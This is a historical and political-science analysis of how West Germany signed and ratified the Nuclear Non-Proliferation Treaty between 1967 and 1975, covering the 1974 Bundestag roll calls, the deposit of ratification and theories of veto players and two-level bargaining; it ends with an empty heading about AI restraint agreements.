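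- The agency would verify Euratom's controls without interfering in the community's other work.
- Safeguards would apply only to nuclear material and would follow its flow at certain strategic points.
- Each member would decide for itself which equipment fell under the export rules.
- The costs would not place an unfair burden on non-nuclear states.

These were largely Stoltenberg's demands. The government had made them conditions for ratification instead of signature, but it had put them in writing to every government with which it had diplomatic relations. A later cabinet would have found it embarrassing to ratify unless they were met.

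The government also used the note to protect civil research. It quoted American assurances that the treaty would not affect work on nuclear fusion and would make fast breeder technology more accessible. It insisted that nobody could prohibit a peaceful activity or refuse supplies merely by alleging that they might be used to make a weapon. It also stated that signing did not mean recognising East Germany.

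The government partly met the opposition's demands on security. It stated its understanding that NATO or an equivalent system would continue to protect West Germany. This was weaker than Scheel's promise on 12 November that Bonn would declare NATO's continued existence a precondition for joining. The government also reserved the right to act in self-defence if it considered the country's supreme interests in danger. But it did not answer Birrenbach, who agreed that a national bomb was unthinkable and asked where West Germany would turn if NATO collapsed and the country left the treaty.

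The debate may have influenced the declaration's passage on the use of force. Birrenbach had complained that the government planned to rely only on the relevant paragraph of the treaty's preamble. In the final declaration, the government also invoked Article 2 of the UN Charter, called these principles an "indispensable prerequisite" of the treaty and said they applied to West Germany without restriction. But this was a West German statement that Moscow had not accepted, and it did not mention the enemy-state clauses. Birrenbach did not get the Soviet commitment he had asked for, which was to cover the whole relationship.

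He received even less on the European option. The government said it was convinced that the treaty would not hamper European unification, but it did not mention European nuclear weapons, defensive or otherwise. Brandt had already told deputies that it would be neither realistic nor wise to go beyond the American interpretation, under which a federal European state could inherit the weapons of a member that already had them. The government did not define "control" in either text, and on disarmament it could only say that it expected negotiations to begin without delay.

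Scheel had argued that it hardly mattered whether Moscow accepted the Western reading of the treaty, because West Germany's security depended on agreement within NATO. This was a reasonable answer as long as the alliance lasted. Birrenbach worried that the treaty might outlast NATO, and no declaration by Bonn alone would have removed that worry.

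## The vote of 20 February 1974 and the road to deposit

Once Euratom and the IAEA had concluded the Verification Agreement in April 1973, Brandt's government could ask parliament to approve the treaty, and it sent the bill to the Bundestag that September. On 20 February 1974 the Bundestag held its final debate on the treaty and the Verification Agreement, then voted on each separately. The CDU/CSU group was divided over the treaty, and the SPD had asked for roll calls, so the published record would show how each deputy voted.

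Karl Moersch of the FDP, parliamentary state secretary in the foreign ministry, spoke last. The chamber was so restless that Richard Jaeger of the CSU, the vice-president in the chair, repeatedly asked for quiet. Rawe, a CDU deputy, shouted twice that the cabinet meeting was over and Moersch could finish. Rawe evidently thought Moersch was filling time until the ministers could get back to vote. Deputies then dropped their cards into boxes for yes, no or abstention, and nobody abstained.

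### The two roll calls

The overall totals in this table are the ones Jaeger announced, as printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *81. Sitzung* (1974). The party figures come from counting the names listed below the totals.

| | Treaty: yes | Treaty: no | Verification Agreement: yes | Verification Agreement: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 209 | 0 | 208 | 0 |
| FDP | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| CDU/CSU | 111 | 90 | 201 | 0 |
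| **Total** | **355** | **90** | **444** | **0** |
| Berlin: SPD | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Berlin: FDP | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Berlin: CDU | 2 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| **Berlin total** | **15** | **7** | **21** | **1** |

The Berlin deputies appear separately because their votes did not count towards passing a law. The United States, Britain and France still held supreme authority in West Berlin and did not accept that the Federal Republic could govern it. Berliners could not take part in federal elections, so the city's parliament chose the 22 deputies. They spoke in debates and sat on committees like the other deputies, but in the roll calls they put cards of a different shape into the same boxes, and Jaeger read out their result after the main one.

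The Berlin CDU was much more hostile to the treaty than the rest of the group, with two deputies in favour and seven against. East and West were already quarrelling over what the 1971 four-power agreement on Berlin meant, which may have made the city's Christian Democrats more receptive to warnings about another ambiguous text that Moscow would help to interpret.

The second vote was almost unanimous. Of the 90 deputies who had just rejected the treaty, 89 voted for the inspection agreement that carried out its Article III, and the other, Geisenhofer, is not on the list for the second vote. Klaus-Peter Schulz, a Berlin deputy, cast the only vote against. The newspapers in 1967 and Stoltenberg in 1969 had complained mainly about inspections, but by 1974 hardly anyone in the Bundestag still objected to them.

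### Who was on which side

Of the 201 CDU/CSU deputies who took part in the first vote, 55 per cent supported the treaty. In the foreign affairs committee, however, eight of the group's fifteen members had opposed it.

Karl Carstens, the chairman of the parliamentary group, voted yes, as did Richard von Weizsäcker, later federal president, and Werner Marx, one of the group's foreign policy specialists. Ludwig Erhard, Gerhard Schröder and Kai-Uwe von Hassel had been chancellor, foreign minister and defence minister in the government that staked so much on the Multilateral Force, but they also voted for the treaty, whose wording ruled that force out. Georg Kliesing had demanded in 1969 that concrete disarmament commitments come before signature, and he voted yes without having obtained them.

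Franz Josef Strauss and Alois Mertes voted no, as did Alfred Dregger, the CDU leader in Hesse, and Manfred Wörner, a defence specialist who later became defence minister and then NATO secretary general. Friedrich Zimmermann, who had attacked the draft in 1967 as chairman of the defence committee, also voted no. So did Jaeger, who then had to announce that the Bundestag had accepted the treaty.

Some surnames appear on both sides of the vote. Ludwig Erhard voted yes, while Erhard of Bad Schwalbach voted no. Karl Carstens, listed under his constituency of Fehmarn, voted yes, while Carstens of Emstek voted no.

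The printed lists do not separate the CDU from the CSU, so they give no official count for each party. The CSU had 48 of the group's 225 seats. One of its deputies, Hans Roser, voted yes, and another, Otto Schedl, appears only in the second roll call. So at most 46 of the 90 votes against could have come from the CSU, and at least 44 came from the CDU. Roser may well have been the only CSU deputy in favour, but the lists are not enough to confirm this.

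In 1968 Strauss had threatened to take the CSU out of its joint parliamentary group with the CDU over the treaty. When the Bundestag finally voted, the CSU opposed the treaty almost unanimously, while the CDU was divided. About half of the treaty's opponents belonged to the CDU, so the vote was not simply a split between the two parties.

Twenty-four of the group's 225 deputies are on neither the yes nor the no list for the treaty. One of them, Kurt Birrenbach, was ill. Mertes read out his report to the chamber, in which Birrenbach supported ratification despite serious misgivings. Kurt Georg Kiesinger and Rainer Barzel, who had led the CDU/CSU through the earlier confrontations as chancellor and as chairman of the parliamentary group, did not vote either. They also missed the vote on the Verification Agreement, which makes it less likely that they were avoiding the treaty in particular.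 The roll call gives no reasons for absence, and it does not show whether Kiesinger, who had put off the decision for so long as chancellor, had any view on the treaty by 1974.

### If the whole group had voted no

The coalition could pass the treaty without the opposition's votes. If all 201 CDU/CSU deputies present had voted against it, the Bundestag would still have accepted it by 244 to 201. At least 22 coalition deputies would have had to change sides to defeat it, and none did.

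Even if all 225 opposition deputies had attended and voted no, they would have lost to the 244 coalition deputies present. The coalition also had 27 absentees, some of whom it could presumably have called in for a close vote.

This calculation treats the coalition's behaviour as fixed. A CDU/CSU group united against the treaty might have unsettled individual Social Democrats or Free Democrats, or made the government hesitate to ask for a vote. But the roll call shows no sign of doubters on the government side. Although the FDP had criticised some of the treaty's terms while in opposition, all 35 of its deputies present voted for it.

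The 111 votes still had some value for the government. They raised its majority from 43 to 265 and made it harder for a later CDU chancellor to disown the treaty as the other side's work. Four-fifths of the deputies who voted had accepted it, including the opposition leader in the Bundestag and a former CDU chancellor.

### "Rejection when acceptance is assured"

Because the majority was safe, some people accused the 90 of a policy of "Ablehnung, wenn Annahme gesichert" (rejection when acceptance is assured). Mertes himself brought up the accusation while explaining the minority's position. On this view, the opponents could satisfy nationalist voters and their own consciences because they knew that others would vote for the treaty and spare the country the consequences of rejection.

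Mertes called this an insinuation. If the minority were a majority, he said, it would ratify the Verification Agreement and suspend consideration of the treaty. He thought Bonn should wait until it was clearer where détente, European unification and the alliance were heading.

The charge is unconvincing for the best-known opponents. Strauss had told Kiesinger in 1967 that he would never consent to the treaty, when he was a minister whose refusal could endanger the government. Mertes had worked against it as a diplomat long before its passage was safe. Their votes in 1974 were consistent with what they had done when their opposition might have affected the outcome. Nearly all of the 90 also voted for the Verification Agreement, the part they said they would have ratified, which fits the policy Mertes described. For the less prominent deputies, the charge cannot be proved or refuted, because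 a roll call does not record motives.

Yet Mertes said only that a CDU/CSU majority would have postponed the treaty, not that it would have rejected it, and this was a concession. A majority that voted no would have had to defend the refusal in Washington and European capitals, which he was not proposing to do. His alternative was much closer to what Kiesinger's cabinet had done for fifteen months than to the vote he and his friends were about to cast.

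Postponement also carried a risk that the minority did not have to bear. According to the Deutscher Bundestag record, Moersch told the chamber that West Germany's partners in the Verification Agreement had assumed they would all join the treaty together. He said it was an open question whether they would accept the agreement from a country that stayed outside. If they refused, Bonn might have to negotiate alone with the IAEA and accept inspections by both the IAEA and Euratom.

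Because the treaty was certain to pass, the split was probably easier for both halves of the group. Carstens did not have to choose between defeating the treaty and discrediting himself with the Western allies, and opponents could vote as they wished without breaking with him. A close vote would have put much more pressure on everyone to agree on one line.

### Bavaria's last motion

The law went next to the Bundesrat, which dealt with it on 8 March. Bavaria proposed calling the mediation committee, a joint committee of the two chambers that looks for a compromise when they disagree about a law. The Bundesrat rejected the motion, according to an editors' note in the foreign ministry's files. The note accompanies a memorandum of 8 May by Ambassador Roth, a ministry official, printed directly after Groll (1974), *Groll an Auswärtiges Amt*.

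The Bundesrat could only object to this law, and the Basic Law required it to go through mediation first. By rejecting Bavaria's motion for mediation, it also gave up its chance to object. The official notice in the Deutscher Bundestag's *84. Sitzung* (1974) lists both the treaty law and the law on the Verification Agreement among those the Bundesrat had allowed to pass.

The states led by the CDU and CSU held 21 votes, exactly the majority Bavaria needed. Each state casts its votes as a block, so the motion could succeed only if all five of those states supported it. The motion failed, so at least one CDU-led state did not support it. The CDU had thus declined to follow the CSU in the second chamber too.

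Even a successful motion would only have delayed the treaty. The mediation committee could not rewrite an international treaty, and the Bundestag could have overridden a later objection with the votes of 249 of its 496 full members. The coalition had 271, so it could have done this alone with better attendance than on 20 February, and easily with the support of the 111.

The constitutional court was hardly a promising route either. The 90 opponents were too few to bring a case themselves. Bavaria could have brought one alone, as it did in 1973, but Roth mentioned no such case in May when he listed the steps remaining before the deposit. He wrote that the only domestic steps left were to sign and publish the laws, and that both were under way.

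The law on the treaty is dated 4 June 1974. Brandt had resigned on 6 May after the arrest of an East German spy on his staff. Helmut Schmidt had succeeded him as chancellor, and Hans-Dietrich Genscher of the FDP had become foreign minister. Roth suggested briefing the incoming minister on the treaty as soon as possible because West Germany was still not bound by it.

### Waiting for the slowest partner

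West Germany deposited its instruments of ratification on 2 May 1975, more than fourteen months after the Bundestag's vote and almost eleven months after the date of the law. Most of the delay resulted from the decision that Euratom's non-nuclear members would deal with the IAEA jointly. The treaty's opponents in Bonn did not cause the delay.

Roth explained that the treaty gave members 18 months to bring their inspection agreement into force, which he counted from the deposit of the ratification. But the Verification Agreement could not take effect until Euratom and all seven non-nuclear member states had told the IAEA that they had completed their own procedures. If West Germany deposited its ratification early and one partner was slow, West Germany could breach the treaty through no fault of its own.

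Each partner was at a different stage:

- Ireland and Denmark already belonged to the treaty and needed only a government regulation to put the Verification Agreement into effect. Roth expected Ireland to issue one within a few months, but Denmark wanted to wait until the other non-nuclear members of the European Community had ratified the treaty.
- The governments of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had asked their parliaments for approval and hoped to have it by the summer. Belgium might take longer, because it had held an early election in March and had only just acquired a minority government.
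- Italy hoped to approve the Verification Agreement by July. Its government intended to send the treaty itself to parliament only after that, and Roth did not expect a result before the end of the year.

Italy's timetable was the main obstacle. Several governments in the Community believed that the Verification Agreement could take effect only once all the countries it covered had joined the treaty, and Bonn was inclined to agree. On that reading, the agreement could not take effect until Italy joined. Roth wrote that West Germany could, in the best case, deposit its instrument of ratification at the end of 1974.

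Italy was taking up the inspection agreement first and the treaty later, the order Mertes had recommended for Bonn. Mertes had cited the Italian plan in the Bundestag as a way to keep fuel supplies without committing the country to the treaty. But Roth's memorandum shows that if the other governments held to their view, approving the inspection agreement alone would bring nothing into force, for Italy or for anyone else. If West Germany had followed Mertes's advice, it would probably have held up the whole group in the same way.

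The Community also had to adapt Euratom's inspection rules to the new agreement, and in May 1974 its Council had not yet adopted the necessary regulation. Bonn was urging the Commission to produce a draft, and Roth wanted to raise the Italian delay at the next meeting of senior officials from the member states.

Bonn had practical reasons for wanting to complete ratification. The United States was supplying nuclear fuel based on Euratom's inspections alone, and Roth warned that nobody could guarantee this arrangement indefinitely. The treaty's first review conference was also due to open in Geneva in May 1975, and only parties to the treaty could take part.

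In March 1974 another foreign ministry official, Randermann, had explained that attendance mattered because he expected proposals at the conference for new restrictions on civil nuclear energy. American officials had already suggested that international controls should cover technical knowledge as well as material and equipment, which he thought would cause particular trouble for uranium enrichment plants. The treaty's critics had presented it in 1967 as a threat to German industry, but by 1974 concern for that industry was a reason to join in time to influence how the treaty developed.

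West Germany deposited its instruments of ratification on 2 May 1975, three days before the conference opened and on the same day as Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The timing suggests that the conference gave the group the deadline it had lacked. The five governments had in the end acted together, as the European Commission had advised in 1968.

### Why Bonn did not deposit in Moscow

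A second difficulty was Article 2 of the law, which extended the treaty to "Land Berlin" (the state of Berlin) without affecting the Allies' rights and responsibilities, including those on demilitarisation. Bonn routinely added such a clause to its treaty laws to preserve West Berlin's ties to the Federal Republic.

In April 1974 the Soviet Union protested against the treaty's extension to West Berlin, first to the American, British and French ambassadors in Moscow and then to the foreign ministry in Bonn. It argued that the treaty concerned security and status, and that the 1971 agreement on Berlin barred West Germany from extending such commitments to the city. It also objected to the word "Land", since the western sectors were not part of the Federal Republic. It rejected Bonn's promise to respect Allied rights on the grounds that Bonn had no authority to decide how far those rights went.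 Soviet officials added that the extension had no practical purpose, because the city was already demilitarised and the United States and Britain, as parties to the treaty, could ensure that it was observed there.

Bonn had expected trouble over the declaration on Berlin that it planned to hand over with its ratification. It would not deposit one without the other, so if Moscow refused the declaration, Bonn intended not to deposit there at all. After the protest, Roth thought a refusal almost certain. He recommended first consulting the three Western powers on how to answer Moscow and whether to attempt a deposit at all.

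The list of treaty actions published by IALANA shows deposits in Washington and London on 2 May 1975 and none in Moscow, although West Germany had signed in all three capitals in 1969. Two deposits were enough to make it a party to the treaty, with obligations to all other parties, including the Soviet Union. The outcome resembled Helmut Allardt's 1968 proposal to treat Moscow differently from the other two capitals, but it resulted from a dispute over Berlin that had little to do with nuclear weapons.

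### What Bonn declared on 2 May 1975

The West German ambassador in Washington handed over two notes with the ratification. One stated that the treaty would also apply to West Berlin without affecting Allied rights. The other contained a six-point declaration summarising the "understanding" on which West Germany was joining the treaty.

A British warning may have influenced that wording. In March 1974 a West German diplomat showed the planned text to Thomson, an official at the Foreign Office in London. The English version then used the word "conditions" for the terms on which West Germany was joining. Thomson pointed out that Britain, as one of the governments receiving ratifications, might not be allowed to accept one with conditions, and that Moscow might seize on the word. The final text refers to an understanding instead.

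The six points cover much of what the CDU/CSU had asked for since 1969, though in cautious language:

1. The nuclear-weapon states should intensify their efforts towards disarmament under Article VI.
2. NATO would continue to ensure West Germany's security.
3. Nobody could interpret the treaty in a way that hampered European unification, "especially the creation of a European Union with appropriate competences".
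4. The treaty must not prejudice peaceful nuclear research and cooperation.
5. Inspections must not put the West German nuclear industry at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.
6. The United States and Britain should keep their promise to open their civil plants to inspection, and other nuclear powers should make similar commitments.

The declaration is far shorter than the nineteen points of 1969. It omits the passages on the use of force, self-defence and the non-recognition of East Germany. Bonn did not withdraw them, since the new text refers back to the old one, but some had become less urgent. The two German states had agreed in March 1974 to set up permanent missions in each other's capitals, as a minister told the Bundestag.

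The third point was the most important to the CDU/CSU. In 1969 the government had said only that it was "convinced" the treaty would not hamper European unification. Now it ruled out any interpretation that would, and specifically mentioned a European Union. The government had promised this declaration while the bill was in committee, and Birrenbach told the Bundestag that he and many of his friends regarded it as an important advance. The declaration may have helped some of the 111 to vote yes.

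The sentence still did not mention nuclear weapons, and the phrase "appropriate competences" could be read in more than one way. An American official welcomed the draft as proof that Bonn shared Washington's position that a new European state could take over a former member's nuclear weapons only if it controlled all of its own defence and external security. The declaration neither forbade nor protected any looser form of European nuclear cooperation that Christian Democrats might have hoped for.

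The decision not to deposit in Moscow also affected this promise. Roth had noted that if Bonn did not deposit there, it would not hand over its declaration there either. Instead, Bonn asked the American government to send the text to all the states that had signed or joined the treaty. The Soviet government, whose interpretation of the treaty had worried Strauss and Birrenbach, would therefore receive West Germany's interpretation through Washington.

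## When the opponents could block the treaty and when they could only delay it

CDU and CSU opponents of the treaty fought it for seven years. For the first thirty-two months, they belonged to the government that would have had to sign it. The table compares the four confrontations.

| Episode | Main objectors | What needed their consent | Their threat | What they obtained | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
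| Public campaign, February 1967 | Adenauer, Strauss, the Springer newspapers, some diplomats | Nothing yet, though Strauss sat in the cabinet | Public attacks and trouble in the coalition | A promised written American interpretation and more time to negotiate | Part of the eleven months by which the complete draft was late |
| Cabinet, July 1968 to September 1969 | Strauss and the CSU, some senior diplomats | The decision to sign, as long as the CDU would not risk a break with the CSU | An end to the joint parliamentary group | No cabinet vote, and a list of points to settle with Washington | Almost fifteen months |
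| Signature debate, November 1969 | The CDU/CSU in opposition | Nothing | Public criticism | A confidential committee session and some of its demands in Bonn's declaration | Sixteen days at most |
| Ratification bill and final votes, September 1973 to March 1974 | 90 deputies, then Bavaria | Nothing | A large vote against, then mediation between the two chambers | A promised declaration on European union | Little: the bill took five months from introduction to vote |

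The table leaves out the longest delay, the 40-month wait for the Verification Agreement. The opponents bear little responsibility for it, because Brandt as well as the CDU/CSU insisted on an inspection agreement before ratification. West Germany became a party to the treaty 82 months after it opened for signature. The government took 17 months to sign, so resistance in Kiesinger's cabinet accounts for about a fifth of the total. After the wait for the Verification Agreement, another 25 months passed while the government prepared the bill, parliament dealt with it and the slower Euratom partners caught up.

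### Whether the CSU had a veto

The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the idea of the veto player, an actor whose agreement is needed to change a policy. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) counts both institutions, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, and parties in a governing coalition as veto players. When a veto player is a group, it agrees by majority. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their positions are further apart. It is also harder to change when each veto player is more united, since a united party has no faction that the others can win over.

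The status quo in July 1968 favoured the opponents because West Germany was outside the treaty. The SPD also had a veto and could have stopped the cabinet from formally rejecting the treaty, but this was of little use because West Germany would remain outside if the cabinet did not vote at all.

The CSU did not have enough votes to block the treaty on its own. It held 49 of the 245 voting seats in the joint CDU/CSU group, so the CDU could outvote it there. The government did not need its votes for a majority either, even though the CSU was a separate party in the coalition. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, writes that Strauss threatened to resign as finance minister and bring down the coalition. Even if the whole CSU had left with him, the CDU and SPD would have kept 398 of the 496 voting seats.

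The CSU's power came from the CDU, because the cabinet could not sign the treaty against the chancellor's party, which did not want to lose its Bavarian partner. When Strauss threatened to end the two parties' joint parliamentary group, he was in effect threatening to create a second veto that the CDU could not control. The CSU had a real veto, but only as long as Kiesinger valued the alliance with it more than signing the treaty.

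West Germany signed the treaty soon after the change of government, which shows that the CDU and CSU together had been able to prevent signature while they were in office. The timing cannot be used to separate the CSU's influence from that of the CDU or Kiesinger, because all three left the government at the same time.

Tsebelis's theory in *Veto Players* fits the broad course of events well. The Grand Coalition had two certain veto players, the CDU and the SPD, and a conditional third, the CSU. In February 1967 they were close enough to agree that West Germany should accept the treaty in principle and press for changes. By July 1968 Brandt wanted to sign within weeks, and Strauss did not want to sign at all. The number of veto players had not changed, but the distance between them had grown, and Tsebelis expects greater distance, like a greater number of players, to protect the status quo.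 From October 1969 there were only two veto players, the SPD and the FDP, and both wanted to sign. They were still the only domestic veto players in 1974, because the Bundesrat could object to the ratification law but not stop it.

Tsebelis's theory fits the CDU less well. It implies that a divided party is easier to win over than a united one, but the CDU's divisions seem to have made Kiesinger more cautious. Tsebelis assumes that a group settles its position by majority vote, and Kiesinger avoided any such vote. When the joint group voted in 1974, a majority of those taking part supported the treaty, but by then the coalition did not need their votes.

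Bonn had tied ratification to an inspection agreement, which also gave Euratom and the IAEA a say. This explains why the longest period, at 65 months, was the one in which no domestic veto player opposed the treaty.

### Using opposition at home to bargain abroad

A government that faces strong opposition at home may get better terms from foreign governments. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables. At one table a government bargains with other governments, and at the other it needs its own parties, ministries and interest groups to accept the result. Putnam calls all the agreements that could win enough support at home the government's "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

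Suppose the possible treaties lie on a scale from 0, the strictest text, to 10, the one Bonn would like best. If Washington can accept anything up to 6 and Bonn anything from 2 upwards, every text between 2 and 6 is possible. If domestic opposition raises Bonn's minimum to 4, the texts below 4 drop out and Bonn can expect a better deal. If it raises the minimum to 7, no deal is possible. A negotiator therefore gains from difficult supporters only as long as some text the other side can accept would satisfy them.

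Demands for a time limit or for inspection through Euratom were useful because Washington could meet them, whereas no wording of the treaty would have changed Strauss's position.

Putnam also distinguishes domestic conflicts in which people want different things from those in which they want much the same thing and disagree only about how much to risk for it. The West German dispute was mostly of the second kind. Nearly everyone would have preferred a looser treaty, but they disagreed about what would happen if West Germany stayed out. In such conflicts a negotiator can point to the hardliners at home, as President Carter's negotiators did in the 1970s when they warned Panama that the Senate had to accept any new canal treaty.

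West Germany also had bargaining power. The treaty could legally enter into force without it, but *West Germany's Signature of the NPT* (2018) points out that Moscow refused to ratify until West Germany signed, and that Washington wanted to ratify at the same time as Moscow. Both superpowers therefore had a reason to take Bonn's difficulties seriously.

There is good evidence that Kiesinger told foreign leaders about his problems at home. He raised the far-right NPD with the American envoy and the British prime minister. In 1969 he told Nixon that "there is division in my country and in my party", as Lanoszka quotes him. West Germany's foreign and defence ministers had made a similar argument in the dispute over the Multilateral Force, saying that the fleet would strengthen moderate German leaders and help prevent nationalist adventures. Washington abandoned the fleet anyway, so such warnings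 did not always work.

It is much harder to show that the argument won concessions on the treaty. Lanoszka lists three main concessions: inspection through Euratom, a twenty-five-year term, and the American view that a federal Europe including Britain or France could have nuclear weapons.

The February uproar cannot have produced the European exception, because William Foster had already explained it to the West German ambassador on 18 January 1967. Bonn later got it in writing. The European Commission had its own objections on inspections, and the other non-nuclear members of Euratom shared Bonn's interest.

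The time limit is the best candidate for a change to the treaty that its West German opponents brought about. Brandt wrote to Secretary of State Rusk asking for more flexible provisions on duration, withdrawal, amendment and review. Kiesinger said that West Germany might be among the first to sign if the treaty became flexible enough. But other countries also wanted an easier way out, and the fact that the text changed after Bonn's request does not prove that it changed in response to Strauss or the newspapers.

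Kiesinger's remark also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a leader is unable to sign a treaty or unwilling to. The final text did limit the treaty's duration, yet West Germany was not among the states that signed on the first day. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a leader cannot keep a promise because his supporters at home refuse to accept it. He adds that outsiders may be unable to tell this from a change of mind, since a leader who has changed his mind has every reason to blame his supporters. Kiesinger's remark was conditional, and he may not have thought the final text flexible enough. But anyone in Washington trying to explain why he had not signed would have had the same trouble as historians have now.

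The most direct testimony still comes from Kiesinger and his former press chief, Günter Diehl, who both described opposition at home as useful in the negotiations. Lanoszka raises only the possibility that Kiesinger's harsh language was a bargaining tool. He quotes no American official who conceded a point because the chancellor could not otherwise get the treaty past his own party.

Kiesinger also weakened any such tactic when, during 1967, he began privately assuring American officials that West Germany would not obstruct the treaty. This may have been sensible diplomacy, but it showed Washington that he would settle for less than his speeches implied.

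After July 1968 domestic opposition was less useful as a bargaining tool, because the treaty text was final and only interpretations and assurances were left to negotiate. The CSU's power to prevent a signature mattered most during this period, although there was less to gain from using it.

Brandt tried to use the two tables in the opposite direction, telling Kiesinger what foreign governments expected so as to shift his own cabinet's position. In Putnam's main example of this method, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt appeared to give in to foreign demands for more government spending. He privately favoured the spending but could hardly have got it past his opponents at home without the summit. In both cases a minority in the government wanted what foreigners were asking for. Schmidt belonged to that minority and was chancellor, whereas Brandt in 1968 was only foreign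 minister, and Kiesinger did not want to be pushed.

### Whether American pressure decided the outcome

Another explanation is that Washington played the decisive role. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, uses West Germany's history between 1954 and 1969 to argue that a powerful state may have to threaten to abandon an ally to keep it from acquiring nuclear weapons.

Miller's largely admiring *Article Review 50* (2016) sets out Gerzhoy's reasoning. An ally in a dangerous position can never be certain that its protector will stay, so it may want its own nuclear weapons as insurance even when the protection looks strong. By Gerzhoy's count, twelve of twenty-seven American allies explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He therefore argues that reassurance is not enough, and that the protector must threaten to leave unless the ally gives up its weapons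 plans and promise to stay if it does. The threat works best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's forces, as West Germany did.

Lanoszka writes that Gerzhoy's case on the NPT depends on a conversation in February 1968 between Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, Kiesinger's envoy. According to the American record, Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign and decided to defend itself with its own nuclear weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and then face a very difficult period in which it might well be destroyed.

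Lanoszka objects that Bonn had already decided against a national bomb, so it was not planning to do what Rostow warned against. He adds that Barzel's memorandum to Kiesinger dealt with how Barzel had presented Bonn's demands and did not mention the threat, and that Kiesinger never signed the treaty.

Rostow warned of what would happen if West Germany refused the treaty and built a bomb. Kiesinger's government was refusing to decide on the treaty but was not building a bomb, and the warning did not cover that. Even a credible threat could therefore leave the chancellor free to postpone the signature for another year.

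Jonas Schneider disputed Gerzhoy's account in a published exchange, Schneider and Gerzhoy (2016), *The United States and West Germany's Quest for Nuclear Weapons*. Lanoszka cites Schneider and Makreeta Lahti for the finding that the Johnson administration chose patience and friendly persuasion over ruthlessness. Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, attributes this choice to Washington's limited means of punishing Bonn, since harsh treatment might have encouraged West Germans to seek revenge for their losses or to become neutral between the blocs. West Germany could therefore resist, even though it was much the weaker partner.

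The dispute over the cost of American troops suggests that threats to withdraw them had limited effect on Bonn. Washington wanted Bonn to buy American weapons to offset the dollars that American soldiers spent in West Germany. Defence Secretary McNamara told his West German counterpart that the United States could not bear the loss of gold unless these purchases continued, a clear hint that it might withdraw troops. Yet after a year, Bonn had paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion in the 1964 agreement. This fairly open threat did not secure payments that Bonn had already promised, so a vaguer one probably would not have secured its signature on the treaty.

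Dependence on the United States still explains much of the direction of West German policy. Lahti notes that a national nuclear force was not feasible for Bonn, since other powerful states would probably have reacted strongly. Kiesinger said in 1966 that West Germany could not reject a non-proliferation treaty, and in 1969 that in the end there was nothing one could do against a superpower and one would have to sign. Egon Bahr, Brandt's adviser, asked in 1968 whether the country could risk acting alone against its allies, and thought the only possible answer was no. These statements describe a country that expected to be isolated and unprotected if it stayed out of the treaty permanently, though none of them refers to a particular American threat.

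Brandt had his own reason to sign. He wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and the Soviet bloc treated the signature as one test of his seriousness. The bloc also wanted West Germany to accept Poland's western border and to stop refusing diplomatic relations with states that recognised East Germany. Signing thus served a policy that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger regarded with some suspicion, so the signature is hard to describe simply as obedience to Washington.

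American pressure does not explain the timing. West Germany depended on American protection as much in the autumn of 1968 as it did a year later, and Washington seems to have pressed less hard in 1969. The Nixon administration largely stood aside when Brandt's government signed. According to one document that Lanoszka quotes, an "absence of pressure" reduced emotional resistance in Germany. The lighter pressure may have helped, but Nixon had been president for eight months before the election, and Kiesinger's cabinet had still not voted. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, likewise dates the final decision to the election that made Brandt chancellor.

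Miller raises another reason for doubt in his review. He asks why West Germany did not foresee the pressure Gerzhoy describes, and suggests that the United States acquired a credible reputation for enforcing non-proliferation only in the 1970s. If so, Kiesinger had some reason to think he could wait without being punished.

Gerzhoy's argument may be stronger on the bomb than on the treaty. Miller finds the evidence convincing that Bonn wanted nuclear weapons and that American threats and assurances made it back away. But Geppert and Löttel find no clear proof that Adenauer had a settled plan to arm West Germany with them. If there was no such plan, Washington had less to prevent than Gerzhoy's argument requires.

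### The same party in 1972 and 1975

In 1972 the CDU/CSU, in opposition, had a chance to block the treaties Brandt had signed with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970, which renounced force and accepted the existing borders as inviolable. By that spring, defections had cost Brandt his majority. On 27 April Barzel came within two votes of replacing him as chancellor, and the next day the Bundestag split evenly over part of the budget.

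For nearly two years the CDU had said it would never vote for the treaties. But according to Time magazine, it did not want to be blamed for killing them once further progress between East and West depended on them. On 17 May most of the CDU/CSU group abstained, and the Moscow treaty passed by 248 votes to 10, with 238 abstentions. If everyone who abstained had voted no, the vote would have been tied at 248, and a tied vote defeats a bill.

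The CDU/CSU group used its numbers to attach its own interpretation to the treaties, and in return it let them pass. The Bundestag adopted a joint resolution declaring that the treaties did not preempt a final peace settlement and created no legal basis for the existing borders.

Two years later 90 members of the group voted against the NPT, which they could not have defeated. The contrast with the ten votes against the Moscow treaty gives some support to the accusation that Christian Democrats rejected treaties only when others were certain to accept them. But in 1972 the group abstained as a compromise to hold itself together, while in 1974 its members openly split. Some of the later opponents, including Alois Mertes, had not been in the Bundestag in May 1972.

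The opposition had no comparable chance with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In it, thirty-five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states, agreed on principles for relations in Europe. The Act was politically binding but not a treaty, so the government did not need a consent law. The CDU/CSU introduced a motion to stop the government from signing, but the coalition voted it down in a special session on 25 July. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt signed a week later.

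Karl Carstens still led the group. He had voted for the NPT in 1974, but now he led the group's opposition to a document that bound West Germany less tightly than the treaty did. Fear of isolation among the Western allies may have helped persuade some deputies to accept the NPT, but it did not stop the group this time, probably in part because the motion could not prevent the signature. The party could therefore object without answering for the consequences.

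The cabinet deadlock of 1968 shows that the CSU was willing to block a treaty when it could. It did so by making the CDU afraid to hold a vote. In 1972 the group would have had to defeat the treaties in a public roll call, where everyone could see who was responsible.

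## What an agreement to restrain AI would face in allied parliaments and coalitions

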